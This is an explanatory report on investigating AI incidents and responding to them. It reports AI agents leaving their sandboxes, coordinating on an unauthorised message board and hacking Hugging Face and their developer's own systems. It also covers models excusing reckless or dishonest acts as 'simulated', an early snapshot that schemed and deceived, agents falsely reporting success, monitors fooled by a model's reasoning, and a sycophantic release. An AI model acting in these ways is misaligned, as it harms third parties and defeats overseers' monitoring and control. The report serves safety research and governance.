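Changing the conditions shows what sets off a behaviour, but to learn why the model has the tendency, investigators have to look at how the developer trained it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward. If the reward signal favours a bad habit, the habit should normally become more common as training proceeds.

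Anthropic used language models to search its training records for mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut is within the letter of the rules. The models flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0% of its late ones. This fall is evidence against the idea that training steadily rewarded such reasoning, but it is not conclusive. The search found nothing nearly as severe as the incident, and for some other models the rate of mild cases in training did not match their behaviour in later tests.

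The search found a possible cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had a fault that made the intended solution impossible. The model was right that the websites were simulated, but a model that spends most of its training in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. These excuses became less frequent during training, though they were more frequent in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models.

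The most direct test of a suspected cause, called an ablation, is to retrain the model without it and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is expensive for a large model, but developers sometimes already have versions that approximate an ablation. Anthropic, for example, had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included some early "alignment environments", tasks made impossible on purpose, in which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Training for the second left these out and also penalised the model for asking needless questions, so the two versions differed in more than one respect. Anthropic's tests showed slightly worse alignment in the second version, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

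After the incidents, the researchers ran a better comparison. They started with a copy of the model from midway through its training, which scored 5.2 out of 10 for biased reasoning on a set of test scenarios, where 10 is the worst. The released Mythos 5, trained further from that copy, scored 4.1. A version trained from the same copy with a wider range of alignment environments scored 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving out these environments a mistake that probably made the model less well aligned.

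This result shows that the extra training reduces biased reasoning, but not where the biased reasoning came from. Similarly, aspirin can relieve a headache that was not caused by a shortage of aspirin. Anthropic reports that it found no single root cause.

Researchers can also add a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour appears. Anthropic had deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so. Reward hacking learned in training can therefore be enough to produce this kind of behaviour, but only someone with access to the training of OpenAI's models could determine whether it did so in them.

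### Removing a cause and training away a symptom

A developer can make a bad result go away without fixing its cause. For the hypothetical coding agent, the developer could keep the grader that reads only the final message and add a penalty for false claims on tasks like the 200 in the evaluation.

Suppose the agent scores one point for reporting success and none for admitting failure, and the new penalty deducts five points whenever a checker catches a false report. If the checker catches a share *p* of false reports, a false report scores 1 − 5*p* points on average. The checker catches nearly all false reports on tasks like those in the evaluation, so honesty scores higher there. On other tasks it might catch 2%, and a false report would still score 0.9 points on average. An agent that can tell the two kinds of task apart will score highest by being honest on the first and dishonest on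 the second. The evaluation would then show no false reports, while customers might see as many as before.

If the developer rebuilds the grader to award the point only when the log shows the tests passing, a false report earns nothing on any task. The developer then does not have to anticipate every situation in which the agent might lie.

Training a model to stop showing the symptom also makes the evaluation unreliable as evidence, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail test. Investigators therefore need to test a fix on cases that were not used to design it, preferably ones that differ from the original cases in more than surface details.

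The damage is worse if the developer penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking led it to hide the behaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly conclude that penalising visible reasoning can make it harder to monitor. The developer then loses its best source of clues for the next investigation.

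Sometimes a developer can do little except treat the symptom, because it does not know the cause or cannot practically remove it. Broad training can still help, as the alignment environments did for biased reasoning. The low biased-reasoning scores of Anthropic's newest models are unlikely to result from training aimed at that measure, because Anthropic was not closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained them. This will be harder to say of future models, since Anthropic's standard pre-release testing now includes three new sets of scenarios modelled on the year's incidents.

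### The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early snapshot of the model to test. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived at high rates when deception would help it reach a goal. Because of these rates, Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside Anthropic.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 links this finding to a fault that its own testers had seen in early snapshots, which obeyed harmful instructions in a system prompt far too readily. The explanation is plausible because tests for scheming often use the system prompt to give the model a goal that it should pursue at all costs. Anthropic investigated the fault and found that it had accidentally left out a set of training data prepared to address this problem. Investigations of models are unlikely to get much closer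 to a root cause than this, and the direct remedy is to include the missing data in training.

Anthropic also traced some odd behaviour to its own earlier research. Transcripts of experiments on a fictional misaligned AI had ended up in the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and an early snapshot of the model sometimes behaved as if it were the character in them. Removing the transcripts would have meant repeating pretraining. Anthropic instead trained the model further to separate its own identity from that character, which targeted the behaviour but left the transcripts in the pretraining data.

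Apollo's published results concern the early snapshot, so the evidence that the released model was better comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests. Those tests could show that later versions were better at resisting harmful system prompts, but not that the model was safe in other kinds of situations. The following month, the released Opus 4 did badly in Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

### Searching old records after a signal elsewhere

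In a look-back review, a company searches its old records for a problem discovered elsewhere. Anthropic began to search its own hacking evaluations on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On the first day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it halted all such evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

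The first search used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering material for an outside inquiry by METR that had not yet begun. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the people who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like, and the first scan would have missed any misbehaviour that left no trace of internet access.

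The second scan also has a weakness, because it used one model to judge another. In separate tests, Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitoring system built on Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Including the chain of thought can therefore make an automated search more likely to miss a case, even though it helps investigators understand the cases they find.

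Reviewing many cases together can also reveal a shared cause that no single case shows. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, which Anthropic names as Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lies in the supply of evaluations rather than in four separate model failures. It also notes that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test.

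The open connection was a cause, since the incidents could not have happened without it. But another case makes it hard to attribute the incidents to the set-up alone. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing its own incidents as an operational security failure and two alignment problems.

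### What outside investigators would need

A company that investigates its own model decides which questions to ask and when to stop. On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that developers investigate in depth the most serious incidents in which agents deliberately act against their users' intentions, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. It also proposed that developers keep systematic records of such incidents. METR had already documented 44 involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

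METR's questions cover what happened and what caused it. Investigators would ask which models were involved, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. To find the cause, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with its source.

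The next day, OpenAI agreed terms for two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The Redwood researcher was working under contract to METR. The table compares METR's proposal with what the three investigators had.

| | METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation, with narrower ones first to establish basic facts | Six days on site, over three visits |
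| Models | Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, mostly from 7 to 13 July |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training data | Searches for similar incidents, ideally with ablations | Outside the agreed scope |
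| Willingness to do worse | Included | Outside the agreed scope |
| Planned remedies | Included | Outside the agreed scope |

Within these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated over an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The activity usually began with agents that had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Anthropic's researchers also found impossible tasks in Mythos 5's training and in the January incident, where the model repeatedly tried to give up but the command to do so failed. Several of these cases may therefore have in common an impossible task with no working way to abandon it.

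The inquiry's scope kept the investigators from following such leads back into training. OpenAI has said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the inquiry covered neither. OpenAI set the inquiry's dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI added last, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators described the behaviour and the agents' stated reasons in detail, but they did not establish how the models came to behave that way, which a root-cause investigation is meant to do.

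Repeated visits improved the evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way show how the attack worked, but they do not reliably show how many agents took part or what the rest were doing. After the investigators objected to these limitations, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. As a result, Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report.

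Three investigators had six days, far too little time to read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain and that the analysts' biases influenced the investigators' impressions. Anthropic's experience with its monitor suggests that an AI analyst may also accept another model's excuses. The investigators could have checked for this more easily with more time or an analyst model from a different developer.

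OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry, and it allowed the investigators to print only thirty extracts of raw reasoning. It commented on the draft's tone and emphasis, and the investigators made some edits in response. They state that, apart from the removals they disclose in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

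Critics object that such an inquiry is not really independent, because the company chose what to show and could decline to invite anyone next time, which gives the investigators a reason to be gentle. The company also gets credit for letting outsiders in. Some of these critics would prefer an investigator with legal powers. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the objection about independence. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from opening up in future, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their findings, took no payment apart from the free computing, and describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming.

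Their reply is a good reason to accept restricted access when the alternative is no access. It is a weaker answer to the objection, because the main risk is that the company will keep the most awkward questions off the agreed list, even if the investigators answer every question on it honestly.

METR's inquiry at Anthropic, announced in September, has broader terms. It runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. Anthropic says METR will see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The announcement does not mention access to training data. METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes its reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report but no report from the inquiry. This is only weak evidence that METR has not yet reported, because the list also omits its report on Hugging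 Face.

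## How known warnings fail to reach a decision

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been breaking OpenAI's restrictions for weeks, and some OpenAI staff had seen them do it. The attack went ahead because those observations did not lead anyone to stop the work in time.

Escalation means passing a signal to people who can stop or change the work. It can fail if nobody sees the signal, if somebody sees it but does not pass it on, or if a person with authority receives it and overrules it. With the hypothetical coding agent, the evaluators might never compare its reports with its log. An evaluator might spot the 14 false reports but mention them only to the colleague at the next desk. Or the head of the product might hear about them and launch anyway.

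These failures need different remedies. Better monitoring would catch false reports that nobody had noticed, but it would not change the mind of a manager who already knew about them. Overruling a warning isn't always a mistake, since many warnings turn out to be false or minor and someone has to judge which ones matter. But when a signal goes unseen or stays with one team, nobody with authority can judge it.

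All three failures look alike from outside, because the work continues in each case. Telling them apart requires a dated record of who knew what. OpenAI published much of that record in its technical report on the attack, released on 26 August 2026. It had hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research concentrated on the days around the attack, so the public account of May and June is essentially OpenAI's own.

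### From the first file to the break-in

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, many without internet access, and meant agents with separate tasks to work alone. The agents could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog storage service that OpenAI hosted on its research network. They discovered that they could also leave files there for one another, and later that they could reach the internet through it. The last column of the table lists actions that OpenAI took later or probably had the means to take.

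| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff knew and did | Action available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote a file to Artifactory, the first known case | No sign that anyone noticed | Limit what agents could write there |
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No sign that anyone noticed | Remove the note and withdraw the faulty task |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access; OpenAI describes no response | Pause the training runs and tell the security staff |
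| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected unusual scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Stop the run and search Artifactory for a break-in |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashed Artifactory | Responders found that the agents had taken administrator control, closed the known routes and rebuilt the service | Find out why the agents had done it |
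| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations | The leaders handling the incident were unaware of the message board | Keep the evaluations off, or monitor them more closely |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone at OpenAI knew | Stop the evaluations, if an alert had reached anyone |
| 19–20 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own network | Staff received an alert, began stopping the evaluation that day and linked it to Hugging Face the next | Stop the evaluation sooner |

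One stray file in April would have worried few people, since an agent could have a harmless reason to write one. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried to get internet access through Artifactory, failed, and left another file. A note left on 12 May read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. A message to other agents is much stronger evidence of a problem than a file alone, because an agent that accepts its isolation has little reason to leave one.

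OpenAI could have found these notes only if a person or program had been looking. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's summary of the case, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many of the company's major training runs and most staff use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack took place. The summary does not specify whether they covered the training runs in May.

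### What one team saw in late May

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the open internet. One team knew, but OpenAI does not identify it or describe what it did with the observation. OpenAI says only that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. Either the team told no one else, or it told someone who neither acted nor passed the news on.

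The delay was harmful partly because the agents were still in training. The research model that was later responsible for most of the attack learned during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were both working. OpenAI searched the records of one training run that contributed to this model and found that probing the surrounding computer systems and sharing data with other agents without permission had both become more common as training proceeded. Training had sometimes rewarded the probing. Besides closing a route to the internet, a pause in late May might therefore have produced a model less inclined to look for one, although OpenAI has not tested this by retraining the model.

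On 26 May, agents doing unrelated research work also found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them without authorisation to set up a repository and a relay on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. But if anyone had recognised what the agents were doing, OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in.

### The decision of 27 June

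A month later, the incident responders had an alert and a good diagnosis. They traced the scanning to ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, and recognised that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Hacking may have looked normal in a hacking test, and an evaluator who sees agents scanning a network during ExploitGym may well conclude that the test is working. But OpenAI had given the agents particular programs to attack, and its own research network was not among them. The responders may also have continued because the message board had caused no harm so far. That would resemble the normalisation of deviance, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the responders' reasons.

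The responders may not have known how serious the situation was. The agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI reports evidence of this only from its investigation on 5 July, after the service had crashed. A search of Artifactory on 27 June might have found such evidence more than a week earlier. By 29 June, the agents were running their own code on the service.

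This case resembles both a warning that was overruled and one that was not passed on far enough. The warning reached people who could recommend a stop, and they decided against one, but it seems to have gone no further. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about a message board that responders had already identified. OpenAI does not say who received the advice of 27 June, or whether anyone wrote it down where the next team would find it.

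The alert appears in the body of the technical report but not in the table of key events at the end. It is also missing from the summary's 16-event timeline, which jumps from 26 June to 4 July. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that staff had considered stopping the run and advised against it.

### The repair and the restart

On 5 July, responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had found, as a security team should after a break-in. The next day they reported the flaw to JFrog. They also rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board.

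On 6 July, the rebuilt service rejected three attempts, presumably by agents, to reach outside addresses. This hinted that agents might reach the internet again. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents did reach the internet, and that afternoon they started a new message board by writing messages in folder names.

The repair failed so quickly because it changed the service but not the models or their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. After the repair, an agent stuck on one of them still had the same reason to look for outside help. OpenAI was about to start the same agents again, so closing the known routes was not enough, though it is a reasonable defence against an intruder who has been expelled.

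Before the restart, OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks, run its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluation, or waited until researchers had read some of the agents' reasoning. Someone would have had to ask why the agents had broken into Artifactory, but no one would have had to foresee an attack on Hugging Face. The leaders handling the incident lacked the two observations, from late May and 27 June, that would most naturally have prompted that question.

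### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had reached any of its data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the subsequent discovery that OpenAI's own agents were responsible "a stunning turn of events".

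At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool reported unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory. OpenAI did not then see a link to Hugging Face. While tracing the activity on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in to its own systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

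The agents set off the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems. The attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier, did not trigger it. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might well have learned what had happened from Hugging Face instead.

### Why the warnings stalled

OpenAI's main explanation is that the behaviour did not fit its categories. It had procedures for safety incidents and for security incidents, but agents that cooperate without permission to cheat in a test are arguably both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first understood the attack primarily as a security issue. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later concluded the failure was as much about alignment as about security. The category problem explains why capable security staff repaired the service and did not investigate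 the models, but it is a less convincing explanation for late May. A team then saw the agents using the internet, which OpenAI had forbidden, so the team needed no new category to recognise that something was wrong.

Unclear responsibility fits the late May observation better. Researchers who see something odd in a training run may assume that security staff are handling it, while security staff may think a model's behaviour is for the researchers to deal with. OpenAI has since promised to specify which teams must respond and who may pause a run, which suggests that this was unclear before. This evidence is indirect, though, because no one has published what the team in May believed its duties were.

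In the days after 4 July, responders treated the problem as an infrastructure fault. It had become urgent only when Artifactory crashed, and the responders were the people who keep such services running and secure. They found the break-in within a day, but then treated it as a flaw in JFrog's software, which they could report and block. That view was accurate but incomplete, and it may have made the incident seem closed.

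The evidence of schedule pressure comes from *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman published on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's technical account does not mention such pressure. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the full article, which DT Next reprinted, executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures.

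If this is accurate, it is the clearest example in the case of a warning that arrived and was overruled. The reporters saw emails, so the account does not rely only on memory. However, the article does not name the two employees, who lacked permission to speak publicly, or print the emails in full. It also discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. In the article, he does not specifically deny the exchange.

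The link between the emails and the attack is also looser than the article's opening suggests. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove most of the attack, so that model's tests cannot have been rushed to meet its own launch date. The article does not connect the executives' answer to the decision of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. But the employees had complained about weak monitoring during testing, and OpenAI later admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. Schedule pressure may therefore help explain why nobody saw some of the signals, though it does less to explain why people who saw others failed to pass them on.

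The same article suggests that warnings from outside did not easily reach the right people either. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, said that his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme. It reached the relevant engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer. The flaw was unrelated to Hugging Face, but an escalation route that depends on having friends at the company is unreliable for any kind of warning.

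### "Could" and "should"

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, regards the difference as important. "Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, which is consistent with everyone having acted reasonably on what they knew, whereas writing "should" concedes that OpenAI fell short of a standard. The summary also describes weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs as a contributing cause of the incident.

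The facts support saying that the developer should have responded in late May, when a team saw agents break an explicit restriction, and on 27 June, when responders had identified the message board and the movement around the network. It is a stretch to say that the developer even could have responded on the basis of the 20 April file. An earlier response might not have prevented the attack, since the agents found new routes within two days of the July repair.

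California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack, and OpenAI's account contains evidence that it did both. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's report gives a slightly different sequence, in which its own alert came first and Hugging Face then provided confirmation.

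IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI as responding that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

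### The new rules, applied to the old events

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its plan for AI safety incidents. It is drawing up severity triggers, which are lists of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level. Its examples include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past other organisations' security controls. These triggers would have covered the agent's attempt to reach the internet on 8 May, the note of 12 May, the observation in late May and the alert of 27 June, but probably not the file of 20 April.

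With such triggers, a research team in late May would not have had to work out whether a message board counted as an incident. The triggers fit the timeline so well partly because OpenAI wrote them after seeing it, and a new kind of misbehaviour could still fall outside the list. They also have no effect when nobody is watching, as seems to have been the case in early May.

The plan also provides for named decision rights, meaning that OpenAI will specify who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. On 27 June, this would have put a particular person in charge of the decision, with on-call staff as advisers. On 7 July, someone would have had to approve the restart, but that person might have seen no reason to refuse, because the leaders at the time didn't know about the message board. OpenAI also says it will specify which teams must take part in a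 response, which might have brought in someone who knew what the team in May had seen.

The most concrete change is a time limit. If a serious alert pages staff and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Previously, an activity continued unless somebody found a good reason to stop it. On 27 June, the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under the new rule they should have paused the run.

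But a pause is firmly expected only for the most severe alerts. A responder who regards scanning as normal in a hacking test could give it a lower rating, and the run would continue. The judgement that went wrong on 27 June may therefore be made earlier, when someone rates the alert's severity. The risk of another mistake will depend largely on how precisely OpenAI words the triggers.

The benefit is clearest in the events of 19 July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and then gives them 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Under this rule, the 12:03 UTC alert would have required a pause by about 13:03. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between 14:30 and 17:37, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. Following the rule should have prevented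 both.

None of these rules covers what the two employees described to the New York Times. They were asking for better monitoring before anything went wrong, and the executives who reportedly refused already had the authority to decide. Neither a severity trigger nor a 30-minute limit applies to a refusal like that. An employee in this position would need a way to raise the concern with someone independent of the launch schedule, such as the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI.

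### Would the new monitoring have worked?

OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the replay triggered an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

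Both figures are the company's own estimates of what would have happened, and there are reasons to discount them. Before OpenAI searched its old training records, it had already used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. If the live system has the same improvements, the replay tested it on a case it had been designed to detect.

The timing is also less impressive than it sounds, because the replayed system might not have paged anyone about the agents' first internet access or the new message board. Agents first reached the internet after the rebuild at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three days before they extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face. An alert 30 minutes after they got online would have given about 76 hours' notice rather than 30, so OpenAI appears to date the escape from a later event, probably on 9 or 10 July. OpenAI could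 reasonably reply that even 30 hours is ample time to stop an evaluation.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. That was ample time to stop the run, but it continued. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if the paged staff do not respond, but this would not help when they respond and decide to carry on.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today describes what appears to be the same incident, reporting that OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. By this account, detection had improved greatly since May. But California alleges, according to IBTimes UK, that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI gives the violation of a critical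 security boundary as an example of a most severe alert. A sandbox escape is close to that, so OpenAI's rule should have led to a pause within about half an hour of the page. If the allegation is correct, the delay between alert and action fell from five and a half hours in July to roughly two in September, still several times what the rule allows.

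## Stopping, delaying or releasing after a concerning result

After a concerning result, a developer can release the model unchanged, release it with extra safeguards or to fewer people, retrain it, delay the release, pause training or internal use, or abandon the release. Developers often combine these responses. After Apollo Research advised against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

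The right response depends on where the danger arises. Restricting customers' access helps if criminals might misuse a model, but not if the model might break out of its sandbox during training. If a developer abandons a release, the model still exists, so employees may keep using it and an intruder could steal it. A pause doesn't fix the problem by itself, so its value depends on what the developer does in the meantime and what conditions must be met before work restarts.

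### What the frameworks require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group advises on a model's safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and the board's safety committee can reverse the decision. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

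In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each argument depends on stated assumptions, so the developer has a clear reason to stop if one of them turns out to be false.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, also requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a "Critical Capability Level". A corporate governance body decides whether the case is adequate. For some levels, the same review applies before large-scale internal use.

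Anthropic leaves the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. In February 2026 it withdrew its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, which was the best-known promise in any of these documents. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It added that tests often could not determine whether a model had become dangerous, and that no company could achieve the strongest protections without coordination across the industry.

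The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not stop its rivals from training their models. But the leading companies are usually close together, so the exception would usually apply. If every company makes pausing depend on what its rivals do, none of them has to pause first. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades developers on safety, criticised several companies for weakening commitments of this kind. The Institute is not neutral, having called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but Anthropic's change is publicly documented. Such changes matter more now that some laws hold developers to their published commitments.

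### Seven decisions compared

A weaker promise does not always lead to weaker action, so this table shows what developers have done. The reasons given are the companies' own.

| Case | Signal, and who raised it | Decision | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Release | Test users liked it | OpenAI withdrew it within days |
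| OpenAI's long-running model, before 20 July 2026 | Staff monitoring internal use saw it evade restrictions | Pause internal use, retrain, add monitoring | Existing evaluations had missed these failures | Limited access restored after some weeks |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | The attack on Hugging Face; early tests of Astra by evaluators | Pause some training for two weeks, and the largest run for longer | Time to secure research systems and extend monitoring | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
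| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Evaluators and experts found Critical hacking ability | Delay, then release with restricted access | Safeguards now sufficient | Rollout began on 3 September |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Monitoring showed that an agent had reached an outside chatbot | Abandon that model; pause work on the most capable ones | A safety case had rested on a false assumption | Training resumed on 1 October |
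| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelve the October release | More time needed to meet safety standards | OpenAI still described it as held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic's training environments, summer 2026 | Anthropic's search of its records found attacks on real systems | Halt outside hacking evaluations; pause higher-risk environments | Improving alignment and security | The pause on environments lasted several weeks |

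The capability thresholds that companies had published in advance explain few of these decisions. Astra's Critical rating triggered specific requirements, and the possibility of that rating contributed to the August pause. In the other five cases, the concern was mainly a model's behavior, and the developer had much more freedom in how to respond.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released an updated version of GPT-4o despite hearing a concern about it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their real interests. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

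Before the launch, the standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

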